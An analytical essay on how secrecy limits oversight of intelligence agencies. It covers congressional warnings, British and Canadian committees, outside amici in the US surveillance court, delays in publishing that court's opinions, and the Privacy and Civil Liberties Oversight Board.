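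The amendment mentioned a secret report that the intelligence committees had received on 2 February 2011. Two years before Snowden's disclosures, emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011), a post on a national security blog, correctly inferred from this and the rest of the amendment's wording that the government was running a secret collection programme under a very broad reading of the Patriot Act.

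Most people had little reason to believe the two senators over their colleagues. Other committee members had access to the same secrets and supported the renewal, and a senator who had misunderstood a briefing could have given the same warning. The warning deserved some extra weight because Wyden and Udall were criticising an administration of their own party, at some political risk. It also proved accurate, but only long after the Senate had passed the extension. The 2013 disclosure caused a public outcry, and two appeals courts later rejected the interpretation that had worried the senators.

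Secrecy also prevented members from correcting a falsehood told in front of them. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least "not wittingly". Senators who knew about the phone records knew this was untrue, but none said so publicly until after the leak, when Clapper acknowledged his error. Nobody followed Senator Gravel's example and relied on the Speech or Debate Clause to disclose the programme.

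### Britain's two accounts of rendition

In July 2007 the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of British parliamentarians with access to secret material, published a report on whether Britain's intelligence agencies had helped the United States carry out rendition, the transfer of prisoners from one country to another outside the normal legal process. It found no evidence that the agencies had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", by which it meant transfers that carried a real risk of torture.

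Disclosures soon undermined parts of the report. In February 2008 the foreign secretary, David Miliband, told Parliament that two American rendition flights had refuelled on the British island of Diego Garcia in 2002, contradicting earlier American assurances on which the committee had relied. A year later the High Court considered the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held in secret and who said he had been tortured in Morocco. In the litigation, the government had produced 42 documents that the committee had never seen, and the judges thought the committee could not have reported on his case as it did if it had seen them.

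In 2011, after the fall of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, papers found in Tripoli indicated that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had helped with the 2004 rendition of a Libyan dissident, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, and his pregnant wife. The British government apologised to them in May 2018.

In June 2018 the committee published two new reports on the mistreatment of detainees, one about 2001 to 2010 and the other about current policy. A 2013 law had given it stronger powers to obtain original documents, and it had reviewed about 40,000 of them. Its main counts for 2001 to 2010 were as follows.

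| What the records appeared to show | Number |
|---|---|
| British personnel saw others mistreat a detainee | 13 |
| Detainees told British personnel that others had mistreated them | 25 |
| Foreign services told British officers about apparent mistreatment | 128 |
| British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence after they knew of or suspected mistreatment | 232 |
| British personnel received intelligence from detainees whose mistreatment they knew of or should have suspected | 198 |
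| The agencies paid, or offered to pay, towards a rendition | 3 |
| The agencies suggested, planned or agreed to a rendition | 28 |
| The agencies supplied intelligence that enabled a rendition | 22 |
| The agencies failed to act to prevent a rendition | 23 |

The last four rows are the most relevant to the 2007 report. Not all of them contradict it, because "rendition" covers more than the extraordinary kind, and most of the other figures concern a subject the earlier committee did not set out to investigate. The 2018 committee also found no evidence that British officers had physically mistreated detainees themselves. Still, a reader of the 2007 report would not have expected such figures.

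The main cause was what the agencies had failed to show the committee. In 2007 the committee depended heavily on the agencies' accounts and on whatever papers they found and chose to supply. Poor searches may have caused some of the omissions. The committee could perhaps have pressed harder for original records, but the agencies could still have withheld sensitive ones, and it had no way of knowing about the 42 documents.

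Even in 2018, Theresa May's government would not let the committee question the officers involved at the time on terms the committee considered workable. The chairman, Dominic Grieve, and his colleagues decided they could not complete a credible inquiry under those restrictions, so they stopped and published what they had. Unlike their predecessors, they told readers which evidence was missing and who had withheld it.

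### Canada's warning about its own parliamentarians

On 3 June 2024 Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) published a warning that turned out to be too strong. Its members come from both houses of Parliament and hold security clearances. The prime minister can order the committee to remove secret material from its reports before publication. Members who reveal secrets cannot rely on parliamentary privilege to escape prosecution.

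The committee examined attempts by foreign states to interfere in Canadian politics. It reported that some parliamentarians were, in the words of the intelligence services, "semi-witting or witting" participants. The public version of the report named no one, so suspicion fell on all 338 members of the House of Commons.

Party leaders with clearances could read the full text, and two of them described it very differently within days of each other. Elizabeth May, of the Green Party, said she was vastly relieved and that there was no list of disloyal members of Parliament, though she thought the police should investigate one former member. Jagmeet Singh, of the New Democratic Party, was more alarmed after reading it and said that a number of members had knowingly helped foreign governments. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, declined to seek clearance, saying the secrecy rules would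 prevent him from speaking freely.

Perhaps May and Singh disagreed mainly about what counts as disloyalty. A politician who accepts help from a foreign diplomat without asking many questions might seem naive to one reader and treacherous to another. Neither leader could quote the passages that would have let the public decide between their accounts, so publishing one paragraph might have been more useful to the public than having two cleared leaders describe what they read.

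The government asked an existing public inquiry, led by Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, to look into the allegations. Hogue had also seen secret intelligence, and in her final report, published in January 2025, she found no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament conspiring with foreign states against Canada. She did find that some members had shown poor judgment or had questionable relationships with foreign officials. She concluded that the situation was perhaps less clear-cut and less extreme than the fears NSICOP's report had provoked.

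It is not clear that anyone misled NSICOP. Intelligence about a politician's private dealings is often fragmentary, and recording that a meeting took place is easier than establishing what the politician understood by it. The committee seems to have accepted a stronger reading of this material than Hogue thought it could support. Its phrase "semi-witting or witting" also grouped people who may not have understood what they were doing with people who did, and the public debate concentrated on the second group. Wyden and Udall's claim was easier to test because it concerned how the government interpreted a statute, which judges could settle once the documents were public.

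Hogue did not name the parliamentarians either. Publishing their names would have been unfair because they could not have defended themselves properly against secret evidence. The public therefore still has to rely on her judgment of the individual cases, though she had the advantage of reviewing the allegations after NSICOP had made them.

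## Outside lawyers in the US surveillance court

The surveillance court's judges depend on officials for their facts, as the intelligence committees did, and in most cases only the government's lawyers argue before the court. Since 2015 the law has encouraged the court to hear from an amicus curiae ("friend of the court", plural amici), an outside lawyer or technical expert who advises it without representing a party. An amicus with a security clearance can read secret papers and dispute the government's case before the judge rules.

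### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, who also sit in ordinary federal courts, and one of them is on duty each week. The court says the government normally sends a draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, questions the government about it and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge then indicates what he or she is likely to do, and the government can add facts, change the request or drop it before filing a final version.

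Refusal rates based on final applications therefore make the court look more compliant than it is. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025. Of the 250 that involved electronic surveillance, the court modified only eight. At the draft stage, however, the court approved 157 of 257 applications as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely. These figures are good evidence against the charge that the judges sign whatever they receive, but they can't show whether a judge missed an objection because nobody raised it.

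When Congress created the court in 1978, most members were reassured by the comparison with police, who also apply for search warrants without the suspect present, according to Patel and Koreh's *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*. The comparison fit much less well once the court began to approve whole programmes. Under Section 702, the judges reviewed general rules for choosing targets and handling data, but never ruled on the individual targets. James Robertson, a former judge of the court, said this made it something like an administrative agency. An application to wiretap one suspected spy mostly raises questions of fact, while a programme's rules raise questions of law that can affect millions of people. A judge who hears only the government's answer to a legal question may overlook other possible answers.

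### The advocate Congress decided against

After Snowden's disclosures in 2013, several members of Congress proposed a permanent special advocate to oppose the government in the court. Depending on the bill, the advocate could have intervened in cases, demanded evidence or appealed. President Obama acknowledged that a judge who "only hears one side of the story" might lean too far towards security.

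Two objections weakened the proposals. The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, warned that a right to appeal might be unconstitutional, because federal courts decide disputes between parties with something at stake, and an advocate for the general public might not qualify. John Bates, a former presiding judge of the surveillance court, argued that an opposing lawyer could leave the judges knowing less. Government lawyers who appear alone have a special duty to disclose facts that hurt their case, and he thought agencies would share less with the court if an independent adversary would also see the information.

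Bates may have been right about how agencies would react, but the duty of candour has not worked very well either. Investigators later found serious misrepresentations in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved the applications without hearing from any opponent.

Congress settled for amici in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. From 1979 until Snowden's disclosures, the court and its appeal court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, were known to have accepted only two amicus briefs, both in the same case.

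### Who serves, and what they may see

The presiding judges of the two courts choose the people on the list. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists six lawyers and four technology specialists. Patel and Koreh complained in 2021 that former national security officials and prosecutors dominated the list. Some Republicans have the opposite worry. After the court added Jennifer Daskal, a lawyer in private practice, in February 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley said the public needed to have confidence in the amici. Fox News' *House passes reauthorization of FISA without warrant rule* reports that he has a bill to give Congress a say in choosing them. The amici mostly work out of sight, which may be why both sides judge them by their careers.

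Under the 2015 act, the court must appoint an amicus when an application involves a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds that an appointment is "not appropriate". In other cases it may appoint one. The exception gives judges wide discretion. Within weeks of the act's passage, Judge Dennis Saylor had to decide whether the NSA could go on collecting phone records although its legal authority had briefly lapsed. He agreed that the question was new or significant but found an amicus "not appropriate" because he thought only one answer was reasonable. Patel and Koreh object that he confused "not appropriate" with "not necessary". They are surely right, because a judge who has heard only one side is badly placed to know whether the other has anything useful to say.

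The public learns how often the court makes such findings but not why. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, congressional committees receive the text of the findings, but the court administrator is not allowed to post it publicly.

An appointed amicus sees only the papers that the court decides are relevant to the job, and needs a security clearance to read them. When the defence lawyer Preston Burton became the first amicus appointed under the act, The Intercept (2015) noted that the court did not necessarily have to share classified information. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists full access among the powers that Congress left out.

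Amici cannot appeal, because they are not parties. The surveillance court can refer a legal question to the court of review, but an amicus has no right to request a referral. The government can appeal whenever it loses. A company that receives a surveillance order is in a much stronger position than an amicus because it is a party. In 2022 one company, whose name is still secret, persuaded the court that one of its services fell outside Section 702, and it won again when the court of review took up the case in 2023. Congress then widened the law in 2024.

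### The 2024 changes

That widening was part of the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which also rewrote the rules on amici. The court now had to appoint at least one amicus for each review of the certifications and procedures under Section 702, unless it found this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. A 2026 report by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) describes amici in a heading as "required to participate" in all the annual proceedings, which slightly overstates the rule given these exceptions.

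RISAA gave amici more work but confined them to the issues the court identifies. It also told the court to choose, as far as practicable, people with expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection. EPIC argues that this criterion shrinks the pool of candidates and threatens its independence. Goitein (2026), a surveillance law specialist at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the act had tilted selection towards former officials and urged it to strengthen the amici again.

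An amicus who has worked with surveillance systems may be quicker to notice when an official's description of one is incomplete, and restricting the issues an amicus can address may help the court meet its legal duty to work fast. But the restriction seems a mistake. Much of an outsider's value comes from spotting questions that the judge and the government have both missed, and under RISAA an amicus who spots one has no right to argue it.

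The rule for annual reviews became much less important when Section 702 was repealed in 2026. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* cites lawmakers and aides who said the court had approved another certification that March.

### How often the court calls them

Patel and Koreh counted 17 appointments of outside lawyers in roughly the first five years. Eight of these came from two disputes, because both courts heard them and each appointment counts separately. This explains a jump in 2018, which was followed by two appointments in 2019. According to EPIC, the total had reached 29 by the end of 2023, and none of the appointments was for an application to spy on a particular person.

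The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported seven appointments in 2024, the year RISAA took effect, up from an earlier average of between three and four a year. The appointments went to five people: Amy Jeffress, Kirby Mayo, David Kris, Marc Zwillinger and Steven Lane. The courts never found an appointment inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay that year. The new rule probably contributed to the increase, though one year of data is limited evidence.

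Earlier, some people on the list had almost no work. John Cline, a criminal defence lawyer, resigned in December 2017 because neither court had given him a case in more than two years. He thought the judges were not using amici as Congress intended.

### FBI searches, 2015 and 2018

Section 702 surveillance also collected the messages of Americans who communicated with the foreign targets. The FBI could search the resulting database for an American's name or email address without a warrant, even when looking for evidence of an ordinary crime.

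In 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan appointed Jeffress, a former prosecutor, to examine the rules for these searches. She argued that the FBI's procedures strayed too far from the purpose of the collection. The government had justified warrantless surveillance by the need for foreign intelligence, but agents could use the results in cases unrelated to national security. In her view this violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

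Hogan rejected Jeffress's legal argument and approved the procedures in November. The statute allowed agencies to keep and share evidence of crimes, and he accepted that searches about ordinary crimes would rarely turn up information collected under Section 702. But he ordered the FBI to report each time agents reviewed an American's information after a search that was not meant to find foreign intelligence, so the court began to check whether such results were in fact rare.

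The amici had more success in the second case, in 2018, when Judge James Boasberg reviewed a new set of procedures with help from Jeffress and two other lawyers, Jonathan Cedarbaum and John Cella. This was mainly because the government had by then reported numerous improper searches by the FBI. In March 2017, for example, the FBI had run searches on more than 70,000 identifiers, such as email addresses, linked to people with access to its buildings and systems.

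Congress had also recently required agencies to keep a record of each search term that related to an American. The FBI recorded its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans, and argued that this was enough. Boasberg rejected that argument in October 2018. He also found that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He adopted the amici's proposal that agents should write down their reasons before reading the contents of an American's messages found in a search. He did not require a warrant for each search, which would have changed the programme far more.

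The government appealed, and the court of review appointed the same three amici. In July 2019 it affirmed Boasberg's decision in part, on the narrower ground that the FBI was not keeping the required records. The FBI then revised its procedures.

In 2018 the amici could point to a specific statutory requirement and many documented violations. Jeffress had neither in 2015, and had to persuade a judge that a practice he believed to be rare was unlawful in principle. Patel and Koreh see the same pattern across the published cases, in which the courts made the government change course only when the evidence of violations was overwhelming, and even then mostly in modest ways.

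The abuses continued after the 2018 ruling. The court found further widespread violations in 2020, and in April 2022 it described broad searches for racial justice protesters and political donors. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 7,400 in 2025, after RISAA and internal changes tightened the rules.

RISAA also settled both of the amici's main complaints in their favour. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the act requires a written justification and prior approval for each search about an American. It also bans most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, the kind of search Jeffress had objected to nine years earlier. Her argument may not have caused the ban, since privacy groups had campaigned for one for years. But members of Congress could read her objection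 and the judge's answer in a published opinion, and decide for themselves that the judge had been too lenient.

### Vetting travellers

A more recent example concerns the vetting of foreigners who want to enter the United States. The NSA could check them against Section 702 data, and RISAA expanded this vetting. An amicus warned the court that the results could reveal the identities of Americans who appeared in the same messages.

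The court responded with limits, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that draws on the PCLOB staff report. In general, the NSA could pass on information about an American in reply to a vetting request only if the information was necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and the NSA reasonably believed that it contained significant foreign intelligence.

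The post suggests that the limits may go too far. If the files connect a traveller to an American drug smuggler, border officials might reasonably want the American's name, even if it has no intelligence value. The post adds that outsiders may not have enough facts to debate the question because so much is still classified. In this case, an amicus apparently changed how a programme worked, but the public can't easily tell whether the change improved it.

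### Measuring the amici's influence

Patel and Koreh conclude that the record of the first five years is "mixed at best". They read the declassified decisions to see whether the court appointed amici in all the important cases and whether it became less likely to accept the government's position. They found three important rulings made without an amicus: Saylor's, the first to apply the new limits on collecting phone records, and the 2016–2017 review of Section 702. In the phone records case, Hogan apparently did not even consider appointing one. They also found that the judges usually sided with the government but had to deal seriously with civil liberties arguments.

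The evidence behind these findings is incomplete, as the paper acknowledges. The two courts had released 45 decisions since the act passed, many of them heavily redacted. Amici were known to have filed briefs in 13 cases, and the public could read those briefs in only six. Amici may have won or lost important arguments in decisions that are still secret.

Their second test also has a weakness. They acknowledge that they judge the amici from the reformers' point of view, and one co-author had previously proposed replacing Section 702 with individual court orders. But an amicus is supposed to improve the judge's decision, and if the government is right, a good decision goes against the amicus. A low success rate could mean that judges were too deferential or that many of the objections were weak.

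Counting rulings also misses changes made to an application before the court rules. The government often revises its drafts after hearing the judge's concerns, so it might drop a doubtful request as soon as the court mentions appointing an amicus. Since 2017, the court administrator has reported each time the court said it was considering an amicus for a new legal question and the government then withdrew or changed the application in a way that removed the question. There were no such cases in 2024.

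That zero is evidence against a strong deterrent effect, at least in that year, but it does not rule out less visible effects. Government lawyers may leave a weak argument out of the first draft because they expect opposition, or drop it after reading an amicus's brief, and neither would appear in the count. The court states that since 2015 it has always required substantive changes before approving a Section 702 application, but it does not say how many of those changes originated with an amicus.

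It is just as hard to tell how amici affected the court's handling of a new drug-trafficking certification. In February 2025, according to ODNI, the court refused to let the government use Section 702 against the drug trade. It then asked amici how the government's legal arguments about drugs would affect the year's other certifications, and approved those in March, according to a press release (ODNI 2025). In April it approved the drug certification. The amici may have contributed to the refusal or to changes that made approval possible, but the official summaries omit their arguments.

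### What outsiders can take from it

When a published opinion sets out an amicus's objection and explains why the judge rejected it, outsiders have good grounds for judging the question of law. They can check whether someone made the argument they would have made and whether the judge's answer is convincing. Hogan's 2015 opinion gives these grounds even to readers who think he was wrong.

Amici offer much less protection against false or missing facts. They work mainly from what the government has given the court and have no staff to search an agency's files. The Justice Department's inspector general, who could examine the FBI's own records, uncovered the misstatements about Carter Page. The court appointed Kris only afterwards, to assess the FBI's plans for improvement.

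An amicus's participation is weak evidence that a programme is lawful. The amicus may have supported the government's position, opposed it strongly and lost, or seen a serious problem outside the assigned issues, and the annual count of appointments would be the same in each case. Unlike the engineer in the dam example, an amicus does not sign a public statement and so cannot warn anyone by refusing to sign one. An amicus who loses cannot appeal or describe the secret arguments in public, so outsiders learn of the disagreement only if the executive branch declassifies the opinion or the brief.

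## Publishing the surveillance court's secret opinions

Before 2015, no law required the executive branch to consider publishing the surveillance court's opinions. In 2007 the court refused to release its rulings on a wiretapping programme. ABA Journal's *In Rare Public Opinion, US Spy Court Keeps Prior Rulings Secret* reports that this refusal was only the third public ruling in the court's 29-year history. After Snowden's leak in 2013, the court published a new opinion defending the collection of phone records, but the original authorisation, then seven years old, was still secret. Jameel Jaffer, a lawyer quoted in the ACLU's *FISA Court Releases Opinion Justifying NSA Call Records Program*, complained that the new opinion was "cobbled together over the last few weeks" to justify the old decision.

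### The duty to review opinions

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which also introduced the amici, gave the job of reviewing opinions to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the American intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions* requires the DNI to consult the attorney general and review every opinion of the two surveillance courts that contains a significant interpretation of the law. The DNI must then publish as much of it as practicable, with redactions if necessary.

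The director can also withhold a whole opinion to protect national security. The attorney general then writes a public summary of the court's legal interpretation, which must include a statement that it is not part of the court's opinion. Readers need that warning because the attorney general's department argues the government's side before the court, and if the government lost, the department would be writing the only public account of why.

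The 2015 duty had no time limit. RISAA added one in 2024, so the director must now finish a review as soon as practicable and no later than 180 days after starting it, but the law sets no deadline for starting.

### How long readers have waited

The time between a ruling and its publication has varied from about two weeks to almost two years.

| Subject of the opinion | Issued | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
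| Unconstitutional NSA collection of internet messages | October 2011 | August 2013 | 22 months |
| Hogan's approval of the FBI's search rules | November 2015 | April 2016 | 5 months |
| The 2016–2017 review of Section 702 | April 2017 | May 2017 | About 2 weeks |
| Boasberg's ruling against the FBI's search procedures | October 2018 | October 2019 | 12 months |
| Some 278,000 improper FBI searches | April 2022 | May 2023 | 13 months |
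| Filters that reach Americans' messages | March 2026 | Still secret on 28 November 2026 | Over 8 months |

The 2011 opinion predates the duty to publish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for its release, and the government was still resisting in June 2013, according to Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013). The government released the opinion that August, during the public debate that Snowden had started.

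Since 2015 the opinions that went against the FBI have taken a year or more to be released. Six opinions are too few to prove that officials delay releasing embarrassing rulings, and an appeal explains much of the delay in 2018 and 2019. The 2017 opinion also described serious violations, yet the government released it quickly, just after the NSA had given up the practice that caused them. Officials can evidently clear a long and critical opinion in weeks when they want to. A slow release weakens the effect of bad news. By the time the public read about the 278,000 searches, the FBI could reply that it had already tightened its rules.

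### The ruling of 17 March 2026

Almost everything publicly known about the content of the latest ruling comes from press reports and from legislators who have read it.

The dispute is about what counts as a search. Suppose an analyst looks up a foreign target, gets thousands of messages, and then filters them to show only the target's exchanges with one other person, who may be American. The rules on approvals, written justifications and records apply if this filtering is a new search, but not if it only sorts results the analyst already has.

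The judge reportedly decided that it was a search. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, and a WIRED report that analysts had been accessing Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling*, which also summarises the Times story, says that the ruling applied to the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, and that the Times relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The judge still authorised another year of collection.

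The government had known about one such tool, the FBI's "participants filter", since at least February 2025. That month the Justice Department told the court that the filter had run searches that nobody had properly counted, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian report based on one by WIRED. The FBI switched the filter off in March and later restored it with changes.

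The Volokh Conspiracy gives a more innocent account of the FBI's filter, describing it as a drop-down menu that officials did not at first regard as a separate search. It says the FBI now records and restricts the filter's use. On that account, the FBI made an understandable mistake about a new legal category and corrected it. But the 2026 ruling reportedly deals with wider problems, and readers would need its text to judge how far the correction met the judge's concerns.

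### What the compliance rates leave out

On 25 March, eight days after the ruling, officials issued a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9% for searches about Americans. According to IBTimes UK, WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings. Laperruque (2026) recounts in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that Kash Patel, the FBI's director, later told a hearing that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant" and attributed the figure to the court.

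Laperruque mainly objects that auditors review only the searches that agents have logged. If analysts used a filter without logging it as a search, both the audit and the annual count missed those uses. At 98.5% compliance, the rate the PCLOB's staff found, about 110 of the FBI's roughly 7,400 searches for Americans in 2025 would have broken the rules. If, hypothetically, agents also made 1,000 unlogged filter searches without approval, the official rate would still be 98.5%, but the true rate would be about 87%.

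Nobody outside the government knows the real number. The FBI's recent figures may be sound if it now logs its use of the filter. The Justice Department's inspector general had found a similar rate, 98.6%, for the year to April 2025, but he said he could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", and he found that the office auditing the searches was short of staff. Officials could have stated every percentage accurately and still left Congress and the public with a false impression.

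### The missed deadline

On 30 April Senator Wyden tried to get Congress to order the ruling's release before voting on renewing Section 702. "Declassification is already required by law", he told the Senate, in a speech reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, objected to including the order in a 45-day extension of the law. Instead, Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, wrote to the executive branch that they expected the ruling to be released within 15 days.

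The committee's leaders could only ask the administration to declassify the ruling, but *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, presented their commitment as a promise to ensure declassification. The administration did not meet the leaders' date of 15 May. On 3 June Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the ruling described "serious abuses" and invited them to read the details in a classified letter.

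In July Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that he expected publication "in advance of the statutory deadline". That deadline is usually given as 13 September, 180 days after the ruling, but strictly the period runs from the start of the review, so the date could be later. However, WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* quotes an official promise of a review "within 180 days of issuance". Cotton and Warner's letter described the review as already under way, and 180 days from the letter ended in late October, so the government has probably missed the legal deadline on either reading.

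On 26 October Wyden and another Democrat, Adam Schiff, demanded the ruling, an explanation for the delay and the names of the officials responsible, all by 6 November. No public answer is known. EPIC had already requested the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the DNI's office agreed on 15 October to fast-track the request and then ignored two emails. EPIC sued on 24 November, and the ruling was still secret on 28 November.

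### Reasons for waiting

The government has not publicly explained the delay, but there are reasonable arguments for it. A ruling about how analysts sort intercepted messages may reveal what their tools can do, which could help foreign targets avoid them. The Justice Department is also reportedly appealing. If the ruling were published now and the court of review later reversed it, the public would have spent months debating an incorrect reading of the law. Boasberg's 2018 opinion was released only after the appeal against it ended. The DNI's office has also changed leadership twice since the ruling. Tulsi Gabbard resigned in May, and Bill Pulte served as acting director until the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in late July.

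Critics can reply that Congress already protected secret methods by allowing redactions and, in extreme cases, a summary in place of the opinion. The law makes no exception for appeals, and ordinary courts routinely publish rulings that are under appeal. The PCLOB's staff had also described the FBI's filter in a public report, so its existence was no longer secret.

The critics have the better argument, mainly because the government has not published even a summary. Its motive is harder to establish. Wyden and Schiff wrote that the delay suggested the government hoped to renew the law "while keeping Congress and the public in the dark". This is partly unfair, since the Justice Department gave Congress the classified ruling in April. Thomas Massie, a Republican representative, read it that month and cited it as a reason to vote against renewal. But voters could not read the ruling to judge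 whether their representatives had drawn the right conclusion from it.

### The claim to a public right of access

In 2013 the ACLU and a Yale Law School clinic asked the surveillance court to release its opinions on the legal basis for several kinds of bulk collection. The ACLU argued that the First Amendment gives the public a qualified right to read important court rulings, with only the redactions that security requires.

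A judge dismissed the request in January 2017. The ACLU reported that all the court's judges sat together for the first time that November and allowed the case to proceed. But the litigation never produced a right of access. In 2020 the surveillance court and the court of review concluded that they had no power to hear such claims, because Congress had given them only a narrow set of tasks.

The ACLU then asked the Supreme Court whether the surveillance courts could consider the claim and whether the right existed. The Supreme Court declined the case in 2021 without deciding either question. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissented. Americans for Prosperity's *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on “secret law”* quotes their objection to the government's "extraordinary claim" that even the Supreme Court was powerless to review the lower courts' decisions. The government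 won without having to show that any particular opinion needed to stay secret, because no court would consider the ACLU's claim.

EPIC's suit avoids this obstacle because ordinary federal courts hear cases under the Freedom of Information Act. A judge can order the DNI's office to process the request, but the act allows agencies to withhold properly classified material. EPIC may well get a firm date for a reply and then a heavily redacted ruling.

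### Why the deadline failed

When the 180 days run out, the ruling does not become public automatically and no official faces a penalty. The decision to publish also stays with officials who have an interest in the outcome. The DNI oversees the agencies whose filters the judge reportedly faulted, and the attorney general's department is reportedly appealing the ruling. In November the two officials, Clayton and Blanche, joined the CIA's director in asking Congress to renew Section 702, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). The CIA had a similar conflict of interest over the Senate's report on its prisons, but there the committee bargained with the agency, a role the surveillance court's judges have not taken on.

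Congress could still force disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that the House intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information. The procedure is much like the one its Senate counterpart left unused in 2014. Congress could also pass a law ordering release, which Wyden attempted.

Congress's strongest leverage should have been its power to refuse renewal, and 23 civil liberties groups urged congressional leaders to use it while the ruling stayed secret. But Section 702 had already expired on 12 June, after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. The government lost little because the March ruling, which EPIC calls "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive", allows collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Clayton testified in November that the lapse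 had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, though he warned that companies might start refusing to comply.

Supporters of renewal hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before Democrats took control of Congress in January. President Trump had complicated that plan in June by demanding that any renewal include his elections bill. By early December, disputes over the war with Iran and the defence bill's cost had put that bill in danger of failing, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

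## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reads classified material about the government's counterterrorism programmes and is supposed to tell the public, in its own words, how they affect privacy and other rights. Its role is more public than that of the intelligence committees and the surveillance court, which do most of their work in secret and publish little of it. The board can only advise, so its influence depends on whether people believe its reports.

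### Five members and no power to give orders

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed a board of this kind, and Congress created one in 2004 inside the Executive Office of the President. Its members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 one of them, Lanny Davis, resigned after White House officials heavily edited the board's first annual report. Later that year Congress made the board a separate agency within the executive branch and dropped the clause that said members served at the president's pleasure. The new board had no members until 2012. Its first full-time chairman, David Medine, took office in May 2013, about a week before Snowden's first disclosure.

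The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and all need security clearances. They serve six-year terms and can stay for up to a year afterwards, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The board needs three members for a quorum.

The law entitles the board to see agencies' records, including classified ones, and to interview officials. This gives it much better access than an amicus, who sees only what the surveillance court considers relevant. But the board can't issue subpoenas itself, so it has to ask the attorney general to subpoena a private company. If an agency refuses a request, the board can only complain to the agency's head. Since 2015 it has also had no right to information about covert action, so it could now be denied information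 about a programme like the CIA's secret prisons.

The board must publish as much of each report as it can without revealing classified information. It writes its own conclusions, but the agencies decide which of the supporting facts stay classified, so in practice the board has to negotiate with them over the evidence it wants to cite.

### Testing the phone-records programme

The board published its best-known report, on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, on 23 January 2014. Members and staff had received classified briefings, questioned officials and reviewed the government's examples of success. By then the claim about 54 plots had shrunk to about a dozen cases in which phone records had played any part.

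The board looked at what the records had added in those cases. It counted confirming something the FBI already knew as a contribution, but a much smaller one than discovering an unknown plot. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". At most, the programme had helped to identify one unknown suspect, the San Diego taxi driver Moalin, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

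This finding has held up well, and the Ninth Circuit's 2020 ruling in Moalin's case supports it. The board also reviewed the narrower system that replaced bulk collection in 2015, under which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones. In a 2020 report, it found that this system had cost about $100 million over four years and had given the FBI unique information only twice. These results are weaker support for the finding because the NSA had far fewer records under the new system.

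The members disagreed about the law. Medine and two others, Patricia Wald and James Dempsey, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, for four reasons:

- When the NSA collected the records, they had no connection to any specific FBI investigation.
- Everybody's phone records could not all be "relevant" to an investigation, as the Second Circuit later agreed.
- The statute did not let the government order companies to hand over new records every day as they created them.
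- It allowed the FBI to obtain records, but the NSA was the agency receiving them.

The report also noted that the surveillance court had approved the programme in 2006 without writing an opinion, and did not fully explain its approval until it published one after the leak.

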